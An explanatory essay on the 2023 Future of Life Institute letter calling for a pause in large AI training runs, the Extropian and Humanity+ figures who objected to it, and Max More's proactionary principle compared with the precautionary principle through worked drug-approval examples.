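# The proactionary principle and the 2023 AI pause letter: objections from Extropian and Humanity+ veterans

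## The pause letter and the transhumanists who opposed it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The objectors included several veterans of the Extropy Institute and Humanity+, two organisations that promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of the human body and mind. One of them, the philosopher Max More, had years earlier written the proactionary principle, which requires anyone who proposes to restrict a technology to weigh the harm the restriction would do and the benefits it would prevent, as well as the technology's risks. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, cited the principle by name in objecting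 to the letter. Other objectors did not use it, and at least one person from the same circles thought the letter far too mild.

### What the institute asked for

The core request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter's date. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data, and one such computation is called a training run. The pause was to start immediately, last at least six months, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

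During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write a shared set of safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. A system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This demanding standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas More's principle presumes that people should be free to innovate. The institute also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

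The letter contains no measure of "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) suggests the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy and says that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it does not propose a figure.

The end date was even less definite. Six months was a minimum, and the letter also said that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Nobody in 2023 could say when such confidence would arrive. The institute's staff conceded in the FAQ that the governance measures on their list would take longer than six months, and they described the pause as a way to get racing companies to coordinate and to channel political will. Yet they answered the worry that other countries would catch up by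 saying that six months is too short for that, which holds only if the pause ends on time. An objector who wants to estimate what the pause would sacrifice therefore has to decide first whether to assume a six-month pause or an open-ended one.

The staff were firmer that they were not asking for a ban on AI research in general or the withdrawal of systems already on the market. They expected the pause to bind only the very few developers able to train models beyond GPT-4. They wrote that present harms such as discrimination and misinformation still mattered to them, and they saw no conflict between this concern and their concern about more powerful models. As a precedent they cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming the work, and great progress in biotechnology followed. A footnote in the letter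 lists other cases in which society "hit pause": human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Many transhumanists would see the pause on germline modification as an example of the harm a pause can do rather than as a success, because they have long argued that parents should be free to use safe genetic enhancement.

Institute staff drafted the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March but reached the press a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures. The early list was unreliable because someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended and people added false names. The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and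 the Future of Life Institute's online version showed 31,810 in August 2026.

Six months after the letter, The Guardian (2023) reported that it had failed to secure a pause at the companies building the most ambitious systems. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, told the paper that he had not expected it to stop them, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" that executives were locked into. Some laboratories did pause in 2026, but for separate reasons. Because no pause followed the letter, neither the objectors' nor the institute's forecasts of what a six-month pause would do have been tested.

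### Calls to stop altogether

On the day the letter became public, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in TIME. He respected those who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He worried about the stage after "human-competitive" AI, when systems become smarter than people. He argued that no one can calculate beforehand where the critical thresholds lie, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He wanted to "shut it all down", and he wanted nuclear-armed states to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

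That spring, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the two proposals in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. One would give research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) a little more time to catch up. The other would halt the scaling of AI models until researchers had solved the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend).

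Critics did not always distinguish the letter's six-month pause from Yudkowsky's permanent, militarily enforced ban. Goertzel's (2023) *Don't Shut Down AI Development* is mainly about the letter, but its title fits Yudkowsky's slogan better than the institute's request, and part of the essay attacks Yudkowsky's belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level) would almost certainly destroy humanity. An argument that defeats the ban may not defeat the pause, and the complaint that six months would change nothing does not apply to a ban that lasts.

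Later proposals moved further from the 2023 letter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, calls for an international treaty to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In September of that year the Future of Life Institute issued its Statement on Superintelligence, which had more than 134,000 signatories by August 2026. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. "Pacing the Frontier", a separate open letter, followed in July 2026. Goertzel, More and the other objectors of 2023 were not responding to any of these three documents, so their arguments need fresh testing before anyone applies them to these later proposals.

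### The Extropy Institute and Humanity+

More and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. They used "extropy", a loose opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The institute held conferences and ran an email discussion list where subscribers argued about life extension, cryonics, digital money, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The institute closed in 2006, when its board judged the mission essentially complete, but the list continued. A commenter on the LessWrong post *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* noted that the list's archives come in two parts, with a gap of about a year and a half between them.

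The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998 to give transhumanism a more academic footing. It took the name Humanity+ in 2008.

More led the Extropy Institute for much of its existence. Natasha Vita-More, a designer and theorist who is married to him, became its president in 2002 and later served as chair and executive director of Humanity+. Goertzel has also chaired Humanity+, but he published his April 2023 essay as head of SingularityNET, which builds a decentralised AI platform, and of the OpenCog Foundation. His work at OpenCog is on an AGI design that competes with OpenAI's approach, so he has both expertise and a stake in the outcome. Anders Sandberg, a long-standing contributor to the Extropians' list, chaired the Swedish transhumanist association and then worked for many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity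 Institute, which Bostrom founded and directed. David Wood chairs London Futurists, a discussion group, and has sat on the board of Humanity+.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological Singularity, led neither organisation, but he debated the meaning of the Singularity with More in public and has praised More's writing. In 2023 he worked at Google, one of the companies to which a pause would have applied.

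### The texts of objection

The objections are few and mostly short, and they do not all have the same target.

- **29 March 2023:** The economist Robin Hanson, an early Extropian, dissents in public, according to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a discussion thread on the Scanalyst forum.
- **30 March 2023:** Goertzel gives his first objections to a magazine with ties to SingularityNET, in Mindplex's *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4* (2023).
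- **April 2023:** Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, explains why he did not sign.
- **26 April 2023:** Goertzel publishes his full essay, which quotes the proactionary principle and applies it to the letter.
- **June 2023:** More publishes "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", an essay on AI risk and regulation in general.
- **26 June 2023:** More defends that essay in a comment under Wood's *The rise of AI* (2023).
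- **2026:** Bostrom publishes a paper on when to build superintelligence, in which he weighs the lives that delay would cost.

Kurzweil's letter is the most concise of these objections. He found the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical and feared that those who agreed to pause would fall far behind corporations or nations that did not. He also thought the benefits of AI in medicine, education and renewable energy were too great to delay. He accepted that the signatories had real safety concerns but believed more tailored measures could address them.

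Goertzel's essay grew out of his remarks of 30 March. In them he made the comparison with free speech, a valued freedom that the law overrides only in extreme cases, and doubted that six months without bigger models would push company executives towards a basic income for the poorest countries. In April he added More's principle, a long argument about the limits of language models, and the figure of roughly 130,000 deaths a day from diseases related to ageing. That figure gives the objection much of its moral weight, because delaying useful AI could delay saving lives.

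More's essay and Bostrom's paper are less directly about the letter. More wrote about the claim that AI would destroy humanity and the kind of regulation people proposed in response. Bostrom wrote three years later about the timing of a technology well beyond GPT-4. Both bear on whether a pause would be worthwhile, but neither should be read as opposing this particular one. The list includes nothing by Vita-More or Sandberg, and nobody can infer their views from those of their colleagues.

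These are individuals' opinions. Humanity+ appears to have issued no official statement on the letter, and the Extropy Institute had closed seventeen years earlier. The Extropians' list was still active, but the known posts from those weeks concern the older question of whether machines can understand. On 26 March, three days before the letter became public, Jason Resch (2023), in *Emily M. Bender*, was disputing with another subscriber whether language models can understand anything. Bender is the linguist whose interview prompted the dispute, and the first author named in the letter's footnotes. A month later, on the day Goertzel's essay appeared, Giovanni Santostasi (2023), in *Symbol Grounding*, was defending functionalism, the doctrine that what a thing is depends entirely on what it does. No thread about the pause is known from that spring, though one may well exist on such an active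 list.

### A tradition on both sides

Yudkowsky came from the same mailing list as More, so the dispute was not one between transhumanists and people who fear technology. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts him among the list's prominent members, with Bostrom, Hanson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. It describes constant surprise at how much of today's debate on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects) the list had covered by 1996. Subscribers still follow Yudkowsky. When he repeated his warnings at the SXSW festival, BillK (2025) passed a report of them on to the list in *Eliezer at SXSW March 2025* and added "Danger, Will Robinson!"

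Some of the early Extropian optimism also remains. The host of the Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* met More through the list in the late 1990s. He loved the mood of that time but found its timelines unrealistic. The recent AI advances that alarmed Yudkowsky, another old Extropian, have made the host far more hopeful about rapid progress, and he now thinks the early forecasts might prove right.

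The sample of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute printed with the letter in May 2023 includes none of More, Vita-More, Goertzel, Bostrom, Sandberg, Wood or Kurzweil. But it lists only slightly more than a hundred of the 27,565 names, so absence from it does not show that someone refused to sign. Goertzel and Kurzweil did say outright that they had not signed. The sample includes Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and his future co-author, did not sign. Bostrom's position is odd because the letter's first footnote cites his book *Superintelligence* as evidence that advanced AI poses profound risks, yet he later wrote the 2026 paper on what would be lost through delay.

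Wood is the clearest example of a Humanity+ figure who wants AI regulated. In his reply to More, which does not mention the pause letter, he rejects a choice between halting advanced AI out of fear and rushing to collect its benefits, and proposes "responsible development" instead. He thinks regulators should tolerate local failures, because people learn from them, but take a different attitude to failures that could cause global ruin.

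In his comment More denied that he had ever offered such a choice. He said his essay ends with a range of measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing, and he wanted the law to hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability rules and insurance. The institute's list also includes liability. More disagreed with the institute, and to a lesser degree with Wood, about who should restrain AI development. The letter called for new authorities dedicated to AI. More thought a central department of AI would almost always regulate in the harmful way he had described, and his classic example was the United States' Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He thought Wood's remark that regulation "needn't be like that" ignored the incentives of agencies and the likelihood that industry would capture them.

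## What the proactionary principle says

More wrote the proactionary principle in 2004 to replace the precautionary principle, a family of rules that favour restricting an activity that may cause serious harm, even if the harm is unproven. The dispute at the time was about biotechnology, not AI. He reworded the principle several times over the next nine years, and some of the changes affect what people can claim when they invoke it.

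### From the 2004 draft to the 2013 chapter

Vita-More chaired the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in February 2004, and Kurzweil was among the keynote participants. Participants criticized the precautionary principle, and More built on their criticisms to write the proactionary principle as an alternative. It was circulating by May, when Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) presented it as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies, regenerative medicine and longer healthy lives.

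The institute published the text as version 1.0, a draft for public comment. *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the freedom to innovate, which More calls "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Anyone considering a restriction should therefore judge risks and opportunities by the available science instead of popular perception, and count both the costs of the restriction and the opportunities it would forgo. They should favour measures with a high expected value that are proportionate to the probability and size of the impact, and protect people's freedom to experiment. Seven more detailed rules follow. Goertzel quoted the short 2004 wording when arguing against the pause letter, although More had revised it at least four times by then.

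Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), is dated 29 July. It says it has nine component rules but lists ten. Its opening gives responsibilities to people who develop and deploy technology as well as to those who would restrict it, and replaces the duty to "protect" freedom with a weaker duty to give it high priority. The rules on openness, simplicity and later review were new. On 8 November, More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, asked subscribers to the Extropians' list for comments on an "almost-final" text, which merged two overlapping rules about priorities and added one about respecting people's tradeoffs. He was then halfway through a book on the subject.

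*The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* keeps ten rules and adds a motto: "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." In August 2010 More posted his longest attack on precaution, a draft chapter of the book, in instalments ending with *Perils, Part 6* (2010). The last restatement is his chapter in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), which reduces the ten rules to five "Pro-Actions" and moves the burden of proof into a preamble. That chapter also discusses extinction, including by a superintelligent AI. More wanted people to discuss such risks without obsessing over them, and he warned that stopping progress to remove them is itself risky.

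### The rules one by one

The 2008 list is the fullest. Its first rule, on the freedom to innovate, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Innovators do not have to show that their work is necessary, because, as More argued in 2010, a determined opponent will call almost any advance unnecessary.

The rule on objectivity requires an explicit, structured procedure. Those who forecast harm should disclose their methods, choose disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate and submit the result to a review panel. By 2013 More had added reference-class forecasting, which estimates an outcome from how similar past cases turned out. The rule gives no weight to public alarm, though More (2006), speaking about nanotechnology, admitted that it is difficult to keep people's fears out of the decision.

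To be comprehensive, the proposer has to compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose without the technology and what its substitutes would cost. The estimate should include delayed or thinly spread effects. One such effect, according to More, is that regulation shortens lives by making people poorer. In *Perils, Part 6* he uses a figure of one extra death for every $7.25 million of regulatory cost, so a $10 billion rule would cause about 1,400 deaths. He calls the figure conservative but concedes that precise numbers are hard to establish. It rests on a correlation between wealth and health that exists partly because sick people earn less.

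Two shorter rules deal with procedure. Decision makers should consider the interests of everyone the decision may affect and keep the process open to them or their representatives. They should also use methods no more complex than the other rules require.

The triage rule ranks threats to human health above threats to the environment alone, within reasonable limits. It also ranks immediate threats above remote ones, proven threats above hypothetical ones, and irreversible or persistent effects above passing ones. A harm that is remote, unproven and irreversible ranks low on the first two of these criteria and high on the third, and More does not say how to weigh them against each other.

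Under the rule of symmetrical treatment, a natural risk counts as much as a technological one of the same size. More's favourite illustration comes from the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones, while the public fears synthetic ones. Anyone who wants to restrict a pesticide would have to compare its dangers with those of the pests and of the plants' own toxins.

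Under the principle's proportionality requirement, a restriction deserves consideration only if the possible harm has both significant probability and significant severity. If the activity also brings benefits, the proposer should discount the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it. Any restriction that is still justified should match the extent of the probable effects and be no broader than it needs to be to work. More's example of a failure is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) response to a patient's death in a 1999 gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He thought the FDA could have required better informed consent or extra safeguards without halting research, and he blamed its reaction for setting the field back by years. More (2006) added that a restriction has to reach the people who pose the danger, because no one building a weapon with nanotechnology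 will submit it to a regulator for approval.

More also wanted people to make informed tradeoffs according to their own values wherever feasible, which favours warnings over bans. For example, a drug that causes birth defects may be very useful to patients who are not pregnant. Whoever imposes a restriction should also decide when to review it, late enough for conditions to have changed but early enough to correct a mistake at reasonable cost. The 2013 chapter extends this duty to innovators, who should keep tracking their products after release, and adds that those responsible for harm should make restitution quickly.

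### Weak and strong precaution

More's 2004 text quotes two standard statements of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, covers threats of serious or irreversible damage. In such cases a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a conference of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in January 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and has no cost-effectiveness clause. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. (More misdates it, to 1999 in one text and 1988 in another.)

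More calls a version weak if it applies only to serious or irreversible harm and strong if it drops that condition. By this definition, Rio is weak and Wingspread is strong. He notes that versions also differ in whether they mention cost and in how much evidence of a causal link they require. He quotes a stricter rule, under which nobody may develop a new technology until science proves that it will do no harm, but he names no source for it. His 2013 chapter opens with a similarly strict version by the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris, which requires action even where the harm is unlikely. Holm and Harris were criticising the principle, so their version is an opponents' summary.

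Most of More's criticism applies to the strong form. He asks whether the precautionary principle would have permitted past inventions such as aeroplanes, aspirin, X-rays and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. A rule against anything that might do harm would have stopped them all, but the Rio wording would not, because it covers only cost-effective ways of preventing damage, and keeping penicillin from patients is not one.

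The most modest form of the precautionary principle is only that people should not wait for certainty before taking precautions. In 2010 More called this "entirely reasonable" when considered out of context, and he granted that American regulators had sometimes used precaution sensibly. He objected that the modest form does not settle any decision, since people are just as uncertain about the effects of restrictions. This is compatible with his 2004 statement that all versions of the principle are inadequate, because he could accept the modest form as a remark about evidence while rejecting it as a way to make decisions.

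The European Commission's version lies between these positions. According to EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, precautionary measures should be proportional, consistent with earlier measures, open to review as new data arrive, and based on the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. More's rules are much the same. The philosophers Holbrook and Briggle argue in *Knowing and acting* (2013) that the two principles differ less in policymaking than they first appear to. They say that once officials write specific rules under the Commission's limits, precaution still makes a difference only in deciding who bears the burden of proof, and only where no regulation already exists. They could examine only the precautionary principle in practice, because no official policy cited More's principle.

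Max More doubted that such limits restrain anyone. The Commission had invoked precaution to restrict imports of beef from hormone-treated cattle, and kept the restrictions after the World Trade Organization ruled that its evidence did not show a real or imminent harm. This supports his suspicion, but a single case cannot show how officials usually behave.

His best-known charge is that the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on innovators. He wrote in 2010 that it makes producing and innovating crimes whose perpetrators are "guilty until proven innocent", and he used the same phrase about innovations in the June 2023 essay on AI that Wood quotes. The charge fits Wingspread, but the Rio text does not assign the burden of proof. The courtroom analogy also needs an assumption he leaves out. Courts presume innocence because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person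 than to acquit a guilty one, so the analogy holds only if blocking a safe technology is worse than allowing a harmful one. That is plausible for aspirin, but it depends on how bad the harm could be. Wood disputes the assumption by treating risks of global ruin separately.

### A drug regulator's two mistakes

More's main example outside AI is drug approval. People die both when a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, which he calls a Type I error, and when it delays, rejects or wrongly withdraws a useful one, which he calls a Type II error.

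Suppose, with invented figures, that a new heart drug will save 2,000 lives a year if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden side effect that would kill 5,000 patients before doctors noticed and the regulator withdrew it. Another two-year trial would show whether it does.

- If the regulator approves the drug now, the expected loss is 10% of 5,000, or 500 lives.
- If the regulator waits, the expected loss is 90% of the 4,000 people whom a safe drug would have saved in those two years, or 3,600 lives.

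A regulator who follows the strong precautionary principle waits, because the drug might cause harm and its maker has not proved it safe, and does not weigh the 3,600 lives. Under More's principle, the regulator approves the drug with warnings, tracks its effects, sets a date for review and holds the maker liable for harm. The Rio wording would probably lead to approval too, because it includes a cost-effectiveness clause.

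The expected harm of approval exceeds the expected benefit once the chance of the hidden effect is above about 44%, where 5,000*p* equals 4,000(1 − *p*). Above that point, More's own rules favour waiting, provided that someone can justify the figure. But suppose that expert estimates range from 20% to 60%, so nobody can show whether the chance is above or below 44%. The strong precautionary principle then keeps the drug off the market, while More's burden of proof allows it. The two principles are therefore most certain to conflict when there is little evidence.

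Max More believed that, in practice, regulators lean heavily towards delay. When they approve a harmful drug, as with thalidomide, the victims are visible and politicians demand to know who is responsible. Hardly anyone notices the patients who die because a drug has not reached the market. *Perils, Part 6* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, but said the hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. More acknowledged, as an exception, that campaigners for AIDS drugs did speed up approvals. The incentive he describes is credible, but one commissioner's testimony does not show how many useful drugs it has held back.

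The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea that killed about 600,000 children a year worldwide. Its maker, Wyeth, withdrew it in 1999, after nine months on the market, because it was associated with a bowel obstruction. More cites an estimate of one extra case per 32,000 vaccinated infants. In poor countries, where he says one child in 250 died of rotavirus, the disease would have killed 128 of every 32,000 children. Even if the true rate of obstruction had been ten times higher and every case fatal, a vaccine that was only half effective would have saved about six times as many children there as it killed.

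In the United States, hospitals can usually treat both conditions, so the case for the vaccine was weaker there. More's rule on comprehensiveness would have required American decision makers to count the children elsewhere who lost access. But he overreaches when he says that blocking the vaccine killed millions. No rotavirus vaccine was available for five years. At the rate he gives, about three million children would have died in that time, so his claim requires that RotaShield would have reached and protected most of them.

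### Three rules it resembles

More's principle resembles cost-benefit analysis in counting lost benefits, but it is a different method. A cost-benefit analyst adds up the expected costs and benefits of each option and chooses the best total. The two methods agree on the heart drug at a 10% risk, but they can disagree when a harm is improbable and enormous. If the drug had a 1% chance of killing 500,000 people, approving it would cause 5,000 expected deaths and waiting would cause 3,960, so an analyst would wait. Under More's rule on proportionality, a restriction deserves consideration only if the probability of harm is significant, and he does not say whether 1% is. His ranking also gives extra priority to the more certain of two threats. Expected value already accounts for probability, so applying both discounts uncertain threats twice. When the totals are too uncertain to compare, a cost-benefit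 analyst favours neither option, whereas More presumes in favour of innovation.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, the worst result of approval is 5,000 deaths and the worst result of waiting is 4,000, so someone using maximin would wait even if the risk of a hidden effect were one in a million. More rejects this reasoning because it ignores probability. He also complains that precautionists apply maximin lopsidedly, imagining the worst about a technology while assuming that preventing it will do no harm. If the drug could save 3,000 people a year, the worst result of waiting would be 6,000 deaths, and a consistent user of maximin would approve it.

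In his reply to Wood of 26 June 2023, More wrote that the principle begins with a presumption favouring freedom to innovate but also helps to determine the most reasonable level of caution and the best institutions to provide it. It is therefore not a call to build as fast as possible. He had already written in 2010 that precautionary restrictions are sometimes justified and that unfettered innovation is not always best. Still, he never meant the principle to be neutral. The 2013 chapter describes it as a process for "maximizing technological progress for human benefit" and warns readers not to mistake its balance for a middle-of-the-road position.

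### Vagueness, missing probabilities and a loaded presumption

More attacked the precautionary principle for being open to almost any interpretation, but critics can make the same complaint about his own. His rules depend on "significant" probability, "reasonable" limits and "feasible" tradeoffs, none of which he defines. He anticipated this objection, replying that the exact wording matters less than the ideas, and that the principle is a structured process whose details come from forecasting and decision tools. The 2013 chapter names several of those tools but does not explain how to use them. His reply works if the principle is a checklist, since an official can use even a vague checklist to remember to count the patients who go without a drug, but not if someone cites the principle as settling a dispute. More himself asked how the precautionary principle could guide decisions if nobody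 takes it literally. Holbrook and Briggle think that letting principles determine an action, rather than guide it, undermines the autonomy that real action requires, and this warning applies to both camps.

A deeper difficulty is that More's rules require estimates of probability and magnitude, and a new technology may have no record on which to base them. Holbrook and Briggle point out that officials invoke precaution precisely when they know a harm is possible but not how likely it is. The economist Alan Randall makes room for precaution on similar grounds. According to the publisher's description of his book on the subject, the standard approach to risk was modelled on well-specified games of chance, which raises the question of how to manage the "unknown unknowns" of the real world.

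More answered that people reduce uncertainty by acting. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions, and a ban prevents that kind of learning. This argument is good for small trials from which everyone can recover, but poor where a single failure might be irreversible. More also writes in his 2013 chapter that greater uncertainty leaves less justification for major policy changes. That maxim requires justification for a new regulation, but not for the arrival of the technology that prompted it.

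One objection is that More's presumption already favours one side. He accused precautionists of unfairly making innovators prove that their work is harmless, and then gave the burden of proof to their opponents. He could answer that some default is unavoidable when the evidence is inconclusive, and that his corrects for regulators who have little to fear from delay. Kevin Kelly argues on his blog The Technium that keeping things as they are in a fast-changing environment carries penalties that may become visible only with time, which is a further reason to distrust the opposite default.

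Companies have distorted incentives too. Holbrook and Briggle cite hydraulic fracturing, in which drillers force fluid into rock to release oil and gas. The drillers gain from acting early and do not suffer all the harm from contamination, while people who depend on the groundwater have reason to wait for better evidence. Under More's rule, those people would have to prove their case, even though the companies may hold most of the data. His demand for restitution gives them a remedy after the harm has occurred, if they can trace it to a company able to pay.

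Separating the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade would help. The Commission's guidelines, as EMFs.info reproduces them, allow officials to decide who must supply the scientific evidence for a fuller risk assessment. A regulator could require the developer to run and publish the tests, and still require whoever wants a restriction to show that the results justify one. More's rules on objectivity and openness fit this arrangement well, but in his preamble he mentions only the burden on those who want restrictions.

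## Whether the letter showed enough danger to justify a halt

Goertzel's essay of 26 April 2023 puts the burden of proof on the people who asked for the pause. The essay is long and digressive, but the argument against the letter comes down to four steps:

1. Halting a technology needs a strong justification, with dangers as clear as those of a mutated killer virus.
2. The Future of Life Institute raised serious questions about AI but did not demonstrate a danger of that kind.
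3. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, cannot become AGI, so bigger ones do not merit the alarm.
4. The pause therefore fails the proactionary test.

Goertzel also wrote that if laboratories stopped at GPT-4, the best chat systems would stay "banal and hallucinatory" and useful applications in nearly every industry would come later.

Goertzel argued that the letter showed no clear danger, quoting the passage in which the Future of Life Institute asks whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. He thought society should consider these questions, but he called them "weak tea" as grounds for an emergency halt, not so different from complaints about the internet or mobile phones. This is fair to the passage, since the four rhetorical questions contain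 no estimate of how likely any of these outcomes is. But he was wrong to present it as the letter's whole case. The institute also asserted that AI systems can pose profound risks, and it cited a dozen books and papers along with public expressions of worry from the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind. Most of those works argue about what future systems might do or catalogue the lesser harms of existing ones. None provides the demonstration Goertzel wanted by recording a catastrophe that a language model caused.

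### Free speech and 3D printers

Goertzel compared the freedom to develop technology with freedom of speech. Most Americans accept a ban on shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, he wrote, but they do not ban speech merely because it might lead someone to do something illegal or immoral. American law is close to his description. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has let the state punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to provoke imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed.

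According to Goertzel, the proactionary principle would allow a ban on a language model that "demonstrably turns everyone who talks to it into a murderous psychopath", or on a 3D printer designed expressly to make cheap bombs out of kitchen ingredients. It would not support a ban on general-purpose 3D printers, even though some can print guns. The chatbot could be banned because it is proven to harm everyone who uses it, and the bomb printer because harm is its purpose. He thought GPT-4 and its successors resembled general-purpose printers, which people can misuse but mostly do not.

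These examples are too far apart to help much with the cases in between. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users made one in every 10,000 of them murderous. It would create 10,000 murderers, even though it had no harmful purpose and left almost everyone unharmed. Goertzel would presumably want to stop that chatbot too. But then the decision depends on the expected number of victims, and a signatory can ask for the same calculation about a risk that nobody has yet observed.

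The word "demonstrably" is also a problem because the letter was about systems that nobody had trained, and no one can demonstrate what an untrained model does to its users. Goertzel could answer that a laboratory should train the model, test it and withhold it if the tests go badly. That is a good answer if the danger begins when the public gets access, but a poor one if a system can do harm during testing or if someone steals or leaks a copy. The institute had considered leaks, since its list of governance measures includes a way to track them.

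### Who has to be confident

Goertzel quotes the institute's demand that developers be confident of good effects and manageable risks before they build powerful AI. He leaves out the next sentence, where the institute adds that this confidence must be well justified and must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". The omission matters because, under that standard, the developer of a spelling checker would need little evidence, while the developer of a system that might replace most office workers would need a great deal. Like the institute, More wanted precautions to be in proportion to the possible impact, but the two sides disagree about who has to produce the evidence.

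The institute was less consistent about how much evidence is enough. A footnote to its phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" cites the OECD AI Principles, which many governments have adopted, as legal precedent. But the words it quotes from those principles require only that AI systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to satisfy. Most governments consider the risk from cars reasonable even though cars kill people every day, but no one could show beyond reasonable doubt that a car will not kill its driver.

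The two sides could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to halt, because they apply different standards. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a successor to GPT-4, and experts disagree widely about whether the new model will do serious harm. The letter's standard would require the laboratory to wait, because it cannot have justified confidence while experts are so divided. Goertzel's standard would let it go ahead, because its critics cannot point to a clear danger.

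Goertzel wrote that it is very hard to balance the risks and benefits of AGI objectively, and that this difficulty leads back to the divide between precaution and proaction. He also quoted Aaronson, who did not sign because the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to the death of his children had too many gaps. Aaronson could imagine ways to fill them, but he could equally imagine GPT-5 saving the world, and he did not see why the first story should be a thousand times likelier. Neither man explained why the training run should go ahead by default when the evidence is this thin. That default rests on a presumption in favour of innovation, which the signatories did not share.

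### Why Bengio signed

Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind these models, comes first in the institute's list of prominent signatories. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he wanted to alert the public to a pace of development that came "at the expense of the precautionary principle and ethics". He would probably not have signed a year earlier, but he changed his mind because progress had accelerated unexpectedly and machines could now pass for human in conversation. He also thought that ChatGPT had intensified commercial competition so much that the less cautious companies were gaining an advantage, and that societies and their laws needed time to adapt.

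Bengio thought malicious or careless people were likely to use tools like GPT-4 and their successors dangerously in the coming years, above all for political disinformation. He also feared that powerful AI would concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries. He was not worried that GPT-4 would turn on its makers, and wrote that the letter does not claim it will become autonomous, which "would be technically wrong". Goertzel's claim that language models cannot become AGI therefore barely addresses Bengio's main reason for signing. Goertzel answered the concern about misuse separately. He thought language models were about as threatening as Reddit or TikTok, which also help malicious people and confuse naive ones, and that the remedy was to change people and institutions.

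Defending the letter's tone, Bengio wrote that no one, including the leading experts, can be "absolutely certain" that these tools could not be used catastrophically. More's complaint about aspirin and aeroplanes applies fully to this strong form of precaution, because no one could be absolutely certain about those either. Further on, however, Bengio took a position much like More's, writing that we should use reason and science to consider all risks according to their magnitude and estimated probability, and that distant risks deserve less weight because they are less certain.

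Bengio instead pointed to chemicals, aviation, drugs and cars, which society regulates, and thought computers deserved similar treatment. Makers of new drugs and airliners must show evidence of safety before selling them, whereas in Goertzel's example of speech the state must justify interfering. The choice of comparison therefore decides who bears the burden of proof. Each comparison fits some uses of a language model, which can write an essay for one person and run a company's software for another, but neither man explained why his should apply to training a new model.

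### Goertzel's three limits and the results of 2026

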